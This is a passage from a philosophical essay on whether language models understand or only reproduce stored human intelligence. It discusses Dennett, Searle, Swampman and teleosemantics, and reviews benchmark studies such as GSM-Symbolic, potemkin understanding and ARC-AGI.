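1. A vending machine made in the United States accepts a quarter by going into a certain internal state. Some metal slugs put it into the same state. Nothing in the mechanism settles whether it is a quarter detector that sometimes makes mistakes or a quarter-or-slug detector that never does. Only the purposes of its makers and users settle that. Suppose somebody ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa of 1966 to 1984 has the same size, weight and metal as an American quarter, and the local Pepsi-Cola company chooses it to detect these coins. The mechanism is the same as before, but now a quarter-balboa is the right coin and an American quarter counts as a slug.

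2. Someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. She can't count on her descendants to look after it, so she builds a robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, learn from its mistakes and make alliances with robots that protect other sleepers. As she can't advise it, it has to form its own plans. It may spend a century on a foolish project, or another robot may persuade it to abandon her. It would probably do well in Turing's test. But anyone who holds that no artefact has more than derived intentionality must say that the robot only seems to plan and decide.

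3. Human beings are machines of the same sort. The biologist Richard Dawkins described bodies as survival machines, which exist because bodies like them helped to preserve the genes inside them. People can have aims that don't serve their genes, just as the robot can have aims that don't serve the sleeper.

4. If the robot's intentionality is derived, then human intentionality is derived as well. A shopping list in someone's head means what it does because of its place in a larger scheme of purposes, and so does a list on paper.

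Dennett also concludes, more controversially, that if the vending machine had reached Panama by mistake, there would be no hidden fact about what its state meant when it accepted its first quarter-balboa. He thinks the same is true of people. Suppose somebody moves Jones to a planet where the animals look exactly like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, he may believe, falsely, that it is a horse or, truly, that it is one of the local animals. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about which belief he has. Dennett thinks there is no such fact if both interpretations fit Jones equally well.

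Dennett (1993) explains in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that he chose such a simple machine so that nobody would disagree about it. Anyone who believed in deeper facts about Jones then had to point to something in Jones's case that introduced a different principle.

### Two ways to take the conclusion

One possible conclusion is that nobody has original understanding, and that the encyclopaedia and its reader are in the same position. Another is that a thing can have thoughts of its own even if something else gave it the means to have them. Dennett accepts part of each. He thinks that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, but he still calls human intentionality real.

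People who say a model can't understand because its abilities came from elsewhere have to reject the view that such an origin never rules out understanding. But accepting that view doesn't show that any model understands. A road sign, for example, is about something but doesn't understand it. The robot is a better candidate for understanding than the sign because it can plan, learn and correct itself, but we would need to check whether any real machine has those abilities.

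Someone who is certain that human thoughts are not derived can also run Dennett's argument backwards and conclude that step 2 or step 3 is mistaken. If step 2 is mistaken, some artefacts could have original intentionality, which most of Dennett's opponents don't want to admit. They are therefore more likely to say that genes and natural selection are not relevantly like the sleeper.

### What Searle means by intrinsic

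Searle is best known for the Chinese Room. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that he asks readers to imagine themselves inside the system, carrying out the program by hand. Someone who knows no Chinese follows the instructions and sends out good answers in Chinese without understanding a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thinks brains produce intentionality through their biology, much as stomachs digest food.

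Searle illustrates intentionality with three examples about thirst. A thirsty person really does want water. A gardener who calls the lawn thirsty is using a figure of speech. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" does have a meaning, but only because French speakers gave it one. Searle calls the thirsty person's intentionality intrinsic, meaning that it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it. French speakers could change what the sentence means, but a thirsty person would still want water even if everyone agreed to describe him differently. Intrinsic intentionality can still have causes, and thirst has an evolutionary history.

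The word "derived" can therefore mean that something has a history that explains it, or that its meaning depends on other people's use of it. Evolution makes human thoughts derived in the historical sense. Dennett needs to connect this with the second sense, in which road signs are derived, and Searle seems right that the connection is weak, since nobody interprets human beings on evolution's behalf.

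However, this distinction doesn't put the robot in the same class as the road sign. Nobody interprets the robot while its owner is asleep, and if she died in the capsule, its internal states would still direct it to sources of energy and away from danger. To deny that the robot has thoughts of its own, Searle must also claim that a program can't produce thoughts, whatever body it controls. He bases that claim on the Chinese Room argument, not on the robot's origin.

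### Nanay's biological objections

Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that Dennett misunderstands natural selection. For human intentionality to be derived from selection, selection must at least help to explain it. Some philosophers of biology, above all Elliott Sober, deny that selection can explain why any individual has its traits. On their view, selection only removes individuals that do badly.

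Suppose an animal has two offspring. One has a useful new trait because of a mutation, while its brother lacks the trait and dies. The survivor has a daughter with the same trait. On Sober's account, the daughter has the trait because of the mutation and because she inherited it, and her uncle's death made no difference to whether she has it.

Karen Neander replies that this overlooks cumulative selection, in which changes build up over generations. Suppose a million animals are born in every generation, and one birth in a million brings a mutation that improves eyesight, but only in animals that already have an earlier mutation. The two mutations will occur together about once in a million generations if just one animal per generation has the earlier one, but about once per generation if selection has spread it to every animal. By removing the animals without the earlier mutation, selection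 makes the better eye far more likely to arise, so it seems to help explain why eyes are as good as they are, even if it doesn't explain why one particular animal has good eyes.

Nanay has defended a version of this reply elsewhere, but here he says only that Dennett's argument depends on a controversial claim. He also concedes that Dennett doesn't need selection to explain why a particular person has intentionality, since it would be enough if selection explained why human beings in general have it.

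His other objection is that a feature isn't derived just because something outside influenced it. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. Calling a computer's intentionality derived makes the much stronger claim that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is for. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to do that.

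Selection worked on ancestors' hearts, so a living person's heart gets its function from them only if it is the same type of thing. Nanay asks what makes it the same type. If the answer is that it has the same function, the explanation is circular. Shape can't define the type, because a fish's heart is a single pump while a mammal's has two separate ventricles, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent can't define it either, because an eagle's wing descends from an amphibian's foreleg but is not a foreleg. Counting only descent from recent ancestors would exclude the foreleg, but he thinks the only way to decide how recent they must be is to ask what selection favoured the organ for, which makes the explanation circular again.

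Dennett may not be stuck in this circle. He could say that a heart is an organ descended from organs that selection kept favouring because they pumped blood. That describes what happened to the ancestors without assuming anything about the function of the heart in question.

Even if the objection succeeds, it may help the case for trained models. It treats computers' intentionality as derived by assuming that a programmer's design explains what they are for. That assumption suits a program someone wrote line by line, but developers who train a language model choose what to reward and don't design most of what forms inside it. Nanay observes that some AI systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines, which makes it more promising to deny that a computer's intentionality is derived. He stresses that he hasn't shown that computers can't think.

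### A designer that understands nothing

Natural selection, unlike a programmer, has no plan. Nanay thinks Dennett needn't worry about this difference, but it is crucial for the stored-intelligence view. If no mind designed the human eye, then the eye preserves nobody's earlier understanding. A language model's training text, by contrast, includes the work of millions of people who understood what they were writing. So the argument from evolution can't show that people, too, merely display someone else's intelligence, because no one designed them.

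Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight, and says that genes "could not be more stupid". He answers that there can be reasons nobody has thought of. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for food, but the cuckoo doesn't know this. Similarly, many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested in 1984 that, before there were churches and bridges, almost the only thing that looked like this was another animal facing the viewer. If so, for millions of years before anyone worked this out, the sensitivity warned animals that something was looking at them.

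When critics contrasted selection with an intelligent engineer, Dennett replied that the two differ only in degree. Some engineers are dull and use whatever solution happens to occur to them, he argued, while others have brilliant insight into the reasons for a design, and none responds perfectly to reasons. It is plausible that selection and engineers differ only in degree in how well they design things. But even a dull engineer can usually say what a part is for, and natural selection never can, so the reply doesn't show that selection has any understanding to pass on.

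Dennett calls this sort of achievement competence without comprehension. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (2009), he takes the idea from a hostile critic, R. B. MacKenzie. In 1868 MacKenzie summed up Darwin's theory as the claim that one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. He complained that Darwin thought "Absolute Ignorance fully qualified to take the place of Absolute Wisdom". Dennett regards this as an accurate account of Darwin's discovery. In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he adds that Turing discovered something similar. Before Turing, computers were people who had to understand mathematics to do their work. Turing realised that one could break the work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without knowing what arithmetic is.

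Both sides in the argument about language models can appeal to evolution. Critics can say that models are another case of competence without comprehension, and that good answers therefore don't show understanding. Defenders can reply that a process with no understanding produced human beings, who do understand. So the fact that a model was trained by mechanically adjusting numbers doesn't prove that it lacks understanding.

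In his postscript, Dennett says the biology behind his argument is uncontroversial, because nobody disputes that bodies are products of a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. That may answer philosophers who found his view of human beings too radical, but a genome still differs from a library.

Education is a closer parallel to training on text than evolution is, because teachers understand what they pass on. A teacher's understanding of a theorem doesn't prevent a pupil from coming to understand it too. How much the source understood therefore seems a poor guide to whether the recipient does, since an ability to understand can come from evolution, which understands nothing, or from teachers, who understand a great deal.

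### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson used an example to ask whether history matters at all. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets his friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy there, and nobody can tell the difference.

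Davidson thought that Swampman wouldn't mean anything by his words or have any thoughts. He couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them. He couldn't mean what Davidson meant by "house" either, because he hadn't learned the word from dealings with houses.

Teleosemantics, a theory that Ruth Millikan did much to develop, leads to the same verdict for a different reason. On this theory, what a mental state is about depends on its function, which in turn depends on what selection or learning favoured it for. The history that matters can therefore include evolution, whereas Davidson's requirement concerns one person's life. In 1984 Millikan had imagined an accidental double of herself and denied that it had beliefs, hopes or fears, because it had the wrong evolutionary history.

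The theory's great advantage is that it explains mistakes. A frog will swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. Snapping at small, dark, moving things kept the frog's ancestors alive because those things were usually flies. That gives a reason to say that the signal from the frog's eye is about food, and that the frog has made a mistake. If the signal meant only "small dark moving thing", the frog would have made no mistake.

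The opposing view is that a thing's present organisation is enough for understanding. If Swampman were given a new argument containing a subtle fallacy, he would find the fallacy by the same steps Davidson would have taken. If he still understands nothing, his lack of understanding makes no difference to anything he does. Supporters of teleosemantics such as David Papineau reply that their theory aims to discover what beliefs actually are, as chemistry discovered what water is, so intuitions about an imaginary creature don't refute it. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that we can't judge an unusual real system just by consulting our intuitions about Swampman.

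Dennett partly agrees with each side. He uses selection to explain where functions came from, but he thinks what a thing can do now is a better guide to its function than what its maker intended. For example, someone trying to make a pocket watch may produce something that is useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight.

History probably matters more for some thoughts than for others. It is hard to see how Swampman could remember a friend he has never met. It is much easier to believe that he understands prime numbers, because people don't encounter numbers the way they encounter friends. One could therefore agree with Davidson about memories of friends and still think Swampman could follow a proof.

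### Whether training is the right kind of history

Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history in which its outputs affected what it became, so someone who accepts teleosemantics might say that its internal states have functions. It would be less clear what those states were about. Suppose a model has an internal state that varies with the distance between two cities. Pretraining would have favoured this state because it helped to predict sentences, so the state might be about cities or only about sentences that mention them. The frog's signal raises the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems makes the case for the model somewhat stronger. If a state helped the model to detect mistakes in its calculations, training would have favoured it for that reason.

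Dretske put particular weight on learning. He told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it from the moment it was made. He still thought the computers of the 1980s had no access to what their symbols meant. His theory also committed him to denying that people or animals have any innate concepts.

Fodor objected that no sharp line separates the period when a creature is learning what a state means from the period when it can misuse that state. Most language models do have something like that line, because developers stop training them and fix the weights, so the objection is weaker for language models than for animals. Dennett objected that if learning can give a state its meaning during one lifetime, selection should be able to do the same over many generations. Innate human concepts could then have meaning too, and it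 would be hard to exclude a machine merely because its useful states came from a long process of trial and correction before anybody used it.

Someone who thinks understanding depends only on a system's present organisation can still use a model's history as evidence of what the model is doing now. A much stronger claim is that two systems with exactly the same organisation could differ in understanding because one came from training and the other from an accident. No test of the systems themselves could confirm or refute that claim.

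### Credit and ability

The stored-intelligence view is appealing partly because people ask about credit and ability at the same time. They need to know how a result came about to decide who deserves credit for it, but whether someone has an ability depends on what they can do.

A pupil who divides 4,371 by 31 and gets 141 can divide, and she deserves credit for the answer, although other people deserve the credit for inventing long division. If she copies an answer from her neighbour the next day, she deserves no credit for it, but she can still divide. Swampman deserves no credit for the papers Davidson wrote, though he could presumably defend them at a seminar. As Block said, a machine that people make intelligent can have intelligence of its own, even if its makers deserve great credit.

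Block's string-searcher deserves no credit for its replies, because other people wrote them, and it also lacks the ability, because it only matches strings.

Copying can count against both a system's claim to credit for a proof and the evidence that it could have found the proof itself, so the two are easy to confuse. Erdős gets priority for his 1977 proof whether or not the model that later produced it had copied it. ProofCouncil should have cited Schwartz, but that doesn't settle whether it could have managed without his paper.

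## Tests with altered and new problems

One way to test whether ProofCouncil could have managed without Schwartz's paper would be to change his problem until the paper was no longer useful. Researchers have run tests like this with much easier problems, either altering a familiar problem or setting one that has no published answer. A system that relies on storage should do much worse once a problem no longer resembles its training text, while one that has the ability itself should do about as well as before, provided the new problem isn't harder.

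An altered problem can still be too close to the original to test understanding. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses her colleague Subbarao Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" for putting together an answer from similar questions and answers in the training text. A system can do this even if the exact question wasn't in that text, so rewording a question isn't enough to rule out approximate retrieval.

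### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed the rules but not the reasoning. One task was addition. In base ten, 45 plus 36 is 81. In base nine, 5 plus 6 makes one nine with 2 left over, so 2 goes in the last column, 1 carries, and the answer is 82. Somebody who has only memorised sums will keep answering 81, but understanding how to carry should make it possible to adapt.

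GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored lower on all of these tasks, even when the researchers told it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% (base ten) | 38.6% (base nine) |
| Working out what a Python program does | 73.5% (lists count from 0) | 24.8% (lists count from 1) |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8% | 53.6% (knights and bishops swapped) |
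| Finding the missing card in the game SET | 100% | 61% (one rule reversed) |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | 98.8% (mostly true premises) | 82.7% (false premises) |

To check whether GPT-4 had taken in the new rules, Wu and colleagues asked it simpler questions about them, such as which number comes next in base nine, and it got 90 per cent of these right. In the chess task it always gave the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly, yet its answers about openings were hardly better than guessing, which would score 50 per cent.

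The results for other bases fit the storage explanation well. GPT-4 did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers often use, than in base nine or eleven, although nine and eleven are closer to ten. A system that uses the general procedure for addition would probably not do better in base sixteen than in base nine.

But storage doesn't explain all the results. When the prompt included sixteen worked examples, GPT-4's score in base nine rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. Its weights hadn't changed, so it must either have already had most of the procedure or have learned it from the examples. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

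They also point out that nobody can guarantee that two versions of a task are equally hard. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the tune in its normal key and then transpose it, which adds a step. But some of the changed tasks may be less new than they look. One was to write a program that draws a house upside down, and the internet probably contains a few such programs.

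Giving the same problems to people is a rough way to check whether the altered versions are harder in general. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then shuffled the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, so in this case the changes seem to have made the puzzles harder mainly for the models.

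### School problems with new numbers

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), used 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. The researchers turned the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. They gave all 5,000 versions to 25 models.

They also made the problems longer. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so the bill is $31. In the hardest version, the rate drops again to 30 cents after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25 per cent discount, so the bill is $18.

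Finally, GSM-Symbolic adds irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
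|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The table supports this better for the small models than for the large ones. GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the numbers changed, although a memorised answer would then have been wrong. It may have learned the method from other people's solutions, but schoolchildren also learn methods that way.

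Critics have also questioned the smaller drops. o1-preview fell from 96 to 92.7 per cent, a difference of only about three problems in a hundred, and a different hundred problems could easily have produced a difference of that size by chance. The fact that nearly all the models did worse on the new versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all faced the same hundred originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to drop.

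Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again. Fifty versions of the same problem aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence, so their analysis gives each problem a difficulty of its own. In its fuller form it is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1V+\beta_2\gamma+u_q.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_q$ is the difficulty of problem $q$. $\gamma$ is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers in the problem, a measure of how large they are. If $\beta_1$ is clearly below zero, the new versions are harder for the model even after allowing for the other factors.

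When the analysis left out the term for large numbers, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in about half of the eight. For five of the eight, the change stopped being significant whenever Długosz and colleagues used a different prompt format, such as asking for a short program to calculate the answer.

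Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under assumptions like these, but they prefer their own assumptions and don't think more statistical testing would add much. This seems too lax a standard for a paper with such a general conclusion. But the reanalysis doesn't show that the models were unaffected, because a test based on only a hundred original problems can miss a real drop.

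Długosz and colleagues left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, where scores drop much further; GPT-4o lost 32 points. The storage explanation is that school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model learns to use every number it finds. Some mistakes fit this explanation. When one problem gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview reduced today's prices by 10 per cent. But this is a failure to apply arithmetic sensibly, not a failure to do it, and a pupil could pick up the same bad habit from the same textbooks.

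The stronger models of 2024 handled irrelevant clauses much better than the weaker ones, but still not well. The 2026 reanalysis also used models from the original list, so these figures are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

One way to test a system is to change a problem and see whether it can cope. Another is to check whether its answers about the same concept are consistent. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why exams work for people.

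Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two is enough to find out. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose them. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if somebody counts $x$ as a correct example or definition and 0 if not. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal F_h$ the set of interpretations that people have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

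$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

Any person who answers these questions correctly must have the concept right, but this guarantee covers only the human interpretations in $\mathcal F_h$. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, and could then answer the questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built. This possibility gives a precise reason for Maudlin's claim that the same answer can be better evidence of understanding when it comes from a person.

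"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the models' definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to say whether something was an example of it, produce an example, or edit one so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

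The models failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. When classifying examples, they gave the wrong answer about 28 per cent of the time, which is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. The models didn't do very well, but they were far from having no idea what the concept means.

In a second test, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classified it as one or the other. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so its classifications often contradicted what it had written. Two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still apply a concept badly.

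Because a correct definition alone may not show understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring several correct classifications. The models' later answers improved only modestly. In response to the objection that people might fail the same tasks, they give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but testing people on the tasks would be more convincing. Some of the tasks may also require a separate skill. Rhyme depends on sound, so a model that gets only text could have trouble recognizing rhymes even if it understands what a rhyme is. This would not explain failures in game theory, which doesn't depend on sound.

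This study probably supports the stored-intelligence view better than the altered sums do. A system that relied on storage would do well at defining a sonnet, because textbooks print the definition, and worse at classifying a poem written last month, which no textbook covers. Still, the examples included recent competition poems and games that economics students had invented for the study. The models classified most examples correctly, so they were doing more than repeating the definitions.

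### Puzzles that don't state the rule

In all these tests, the model either had already learned the rule or was given it in the prompt. In the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to test how well a system learns, the rule is hidden.

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one task, the answer is whatever lies inside the largest rectangle. The puzzles are meant to need only very basic knowledge about objects, small numbers and shapes. Chollet made 1,000 of them and kept 200 private so that nobody could train on their answers.

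ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids, but its tasks combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on the context. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use what they have learned on later levels. The score depends partly on how many actions they take.

In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. According to Mitchell, this cost nearly $5,000 per task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at 52 cents per task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified the score.

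A solver can produce the correct grid without finding the intended rule. Mitchell's group gave o3, two other reasoning models and human volunteers a simpler set of puzzles called ConceptARC, and asked them to state the rule for each puzzle. Among correct grids, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the models. The models received the grids as numbers, with 8 standing for light blue, and sometimes gave rules about the numbers when the puzzle was about horizontal and vertical shapes. Such a rule can fit the examples but fail on a similar puzzle in other colours.

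A model might make up its stated rule afterwards. Mitchell thinks this is unlikely here, because the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. She also found the opposite error, where models given pictures instead of numbers sometimes stated the right rule but got the size of the grid wrong. So the scores can make a model look better or worse at abstract reasoning than it is.

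A player is less likely to succeed at ARC-AGI-3 with a rule that only happens to fit, because it has to act on what it has worked out. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that people can solve all of the games. Its scores for the leading models in 2026 were as follows.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
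| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the last two scores come from the same model on the same day. The difference between them reflects the harness, the program around the model, rather than progress in the model itself. The Standard harness doesn't favour any provider, so the foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it as it works. The 99.9 per cent is a real result for the model with those features, but it can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 5's 30 per cent.

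Even 62.7 per cent is a very large rise in less than six months. Some of it may come from practice, since developers could build similar games once they had seen the format. But the training text is very unlikely to contain solutions to the private games. A defender of the stored-intelligence view would have to say the model had stored general habits for exploring unfamiliar games. People have such habits too, and we normally call it an ability when someone uses them to win a game they have never seen.

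### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems, unlike ARC puzzles, have no known answer. A correct solution therefore can't be a copy unless it turns out that somebody had already solved the problem, as with the first Erdős problem that Barreto and Price tackled.

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 68 unsolved Erdős problems in its FrontierMath Erdős test, and the model solved two of them in the official run. The 66 failures mean very little, because mathematicians had failed to solve those problems too. The two successes are much more informative, unless someone finds an older proof that would have made them easy.

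OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts that the company published on 6 October 2026, all written by a model it hasn't released. Many include a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such a proof could contain errors. One of these results is a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

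It is too early to say how many of the manuscripts will hold up. A Lean check is excellent evidence that the conclusion follows, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The check also doesn't show whether a result is new or how closely its proof follows an existing one. If precedents were as common as they were for the Erdős problems, about 200 of the 722 manuscripts would have one. The number of successes would also be easier to interpret alongside the number of problems the model tried.

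### A player that never saw a human game

Even when a problem is new, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner case because it had no human games to learn from. It started with the rules of Go and random moves, as David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

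Its neural network looks at a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each move, $\mathbf p$, and the other is an estimate $v$ of who will win. The program uses these to look ahead, which gives it better probabilities for the next move, $\boldsymbol\pi$. It plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

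$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\mathsf T}\log\mathbf p,$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first term makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second makes it choose straight away the moves that it previously found only by looking ahead. The improved network can then look ahead more effectively, and the cycle starts again.

After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on expert human games. This network predicted human players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way.

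Stored human moves can't explain this, because the program had none. People supplied the rules, the learning method and the goal of winning, but on Block's account the resulting ability is still the machine's own.

Chollet's objection still applies, though. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many in three days. Its skill came from all this experience, and the trained network could play only Go. So AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can develop a skill that no person had, but it doesn't show that the system learned efficiently or had any general intelligence.

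It also doesn't show where a language model's mathematical ability comes from. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems works on a similar principle, but a language model is trained on textbooks first.

### Using a map and making one

These tests measure several different abilities, so adding up the results is misleading. Yiling Wu's preprint about map users and mapmakers, in which two systems shared a map of six places, offers a way to separate these abilities.

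Suppose the places are labelled A to F, and passages connect A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and B–E. To get from A to F, both systems search outwards from A rather than looking up the answer in a list of routes. They reach B after one step, C and E after two, and D and F after three, so the shortest route is A–B–E–F.

Now both systems receive reports about another environment with the same six places. Six places can have fifteen connections, so there are $2^{15}=32{,}768$ possible maps, and a full set of fifteen reports identifies one of them. Suppose that A and F are now directly connected and there is no passage between A and B. The system that can learn writes down a new map and answers A–F. The other still answers A–B–E–F, which is impossible in the new environment.

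No question about the first map could have revealed this difference, so a system's success in applying knowledge does not show whether it can acquire knowledge of the same kind.

Wu distinguishes five kinds of attribution, meaning five things that evidence might justify saying a system can do. Wu places ARC among the tests of learning from examples. The other tests in the table are placed according to what they give the solver.

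| What the system can do | Tests that bear on it | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the same thing when its presentation changes | School problems with only the names changed | Learning to recognise something new |
| Apply a rule or structure it already has to new cases | School problems with new numbers or irrelevant clauses, the potemkin tasks, most open mathematical problems | Discovering the rule or structure |
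| Acquire a rule from a full description and use it | Rearranged chess, Python with changed lists | Finding the rule from examples |
| Acquire a rule from observations | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Choosing which observations to make |
| Retain what it has acquired and use it again | ARC-AGI-3, but only from one level to the next | Building up knowledge over longer periods |

A system might keep a map for years without being able to make one, while another might make an excellent map and lose it when its memory is cleared, so these are not successive stages. Base-nine addition doesn't fit neatly into one row, since GPT-4's training data certainly included material about other bases. Putting sixteen worked examples in the prompt brought the test closer to one of learning from observations.

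A system that can learn a rule from a description may still be unable to learn it from examples. Wu imagines devices that may or may not have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and six possible rules for which devices belong to a category. One system can follow any of the six rules once it is told the rule, but it can't work out which rule fits a set of labelled devices. Six well-chosen labelled devices would be enough to identify the rule, so the system lacks only a way to use the information it has.

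ARC-AGI-3 also requires the player to gather its own evidence. Suppose two systems are equally good at finding the rule from labelled devices, and each may ask for sixteen labels. One system asks about each of the sixteen possible devices once and finds the rule, while the other asks about the same device sixteen times and learns almost nothing. A grid puzzle couldn't reveal this difference, because it supplies the examples, but a game without instructions could.

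On this scheme, the most impressive results don't necessarily test the most demanding kind of learning. A solution to an open problem may be an unnoticed consequence of existing mathematics. Wu counts finding such a consequence as a real cognitive achievement, and it is evidence against the claim that a model only repeats what people have worked out. But a puzzle with coloured squares may be a better test of whether the model can learn a new rule.

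A test result also has to be credited to the right system. When a program generates possible rules, checks them against the examples and runs the best one, Wu credits the whole arrangement with the solution, and not automatically the language model inside it. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The Provider Adapter harness may mainly have helped the model retain what it had already worked out, in which case the model still did the learning. But a harness can also do part of the reasoning, and the difference between the scores doesn't show which happened.

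Even an ideal set of tests can include only some of the possible cases, so no list of correct answers could establish that the map users' search always finds a shortest route. Wu can show this from how the search works. It finds every place one step away before any place two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to a place must be a shortest one. This holds for any accurate map, including maps that nobody has tried.

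## What the inner workings of models show

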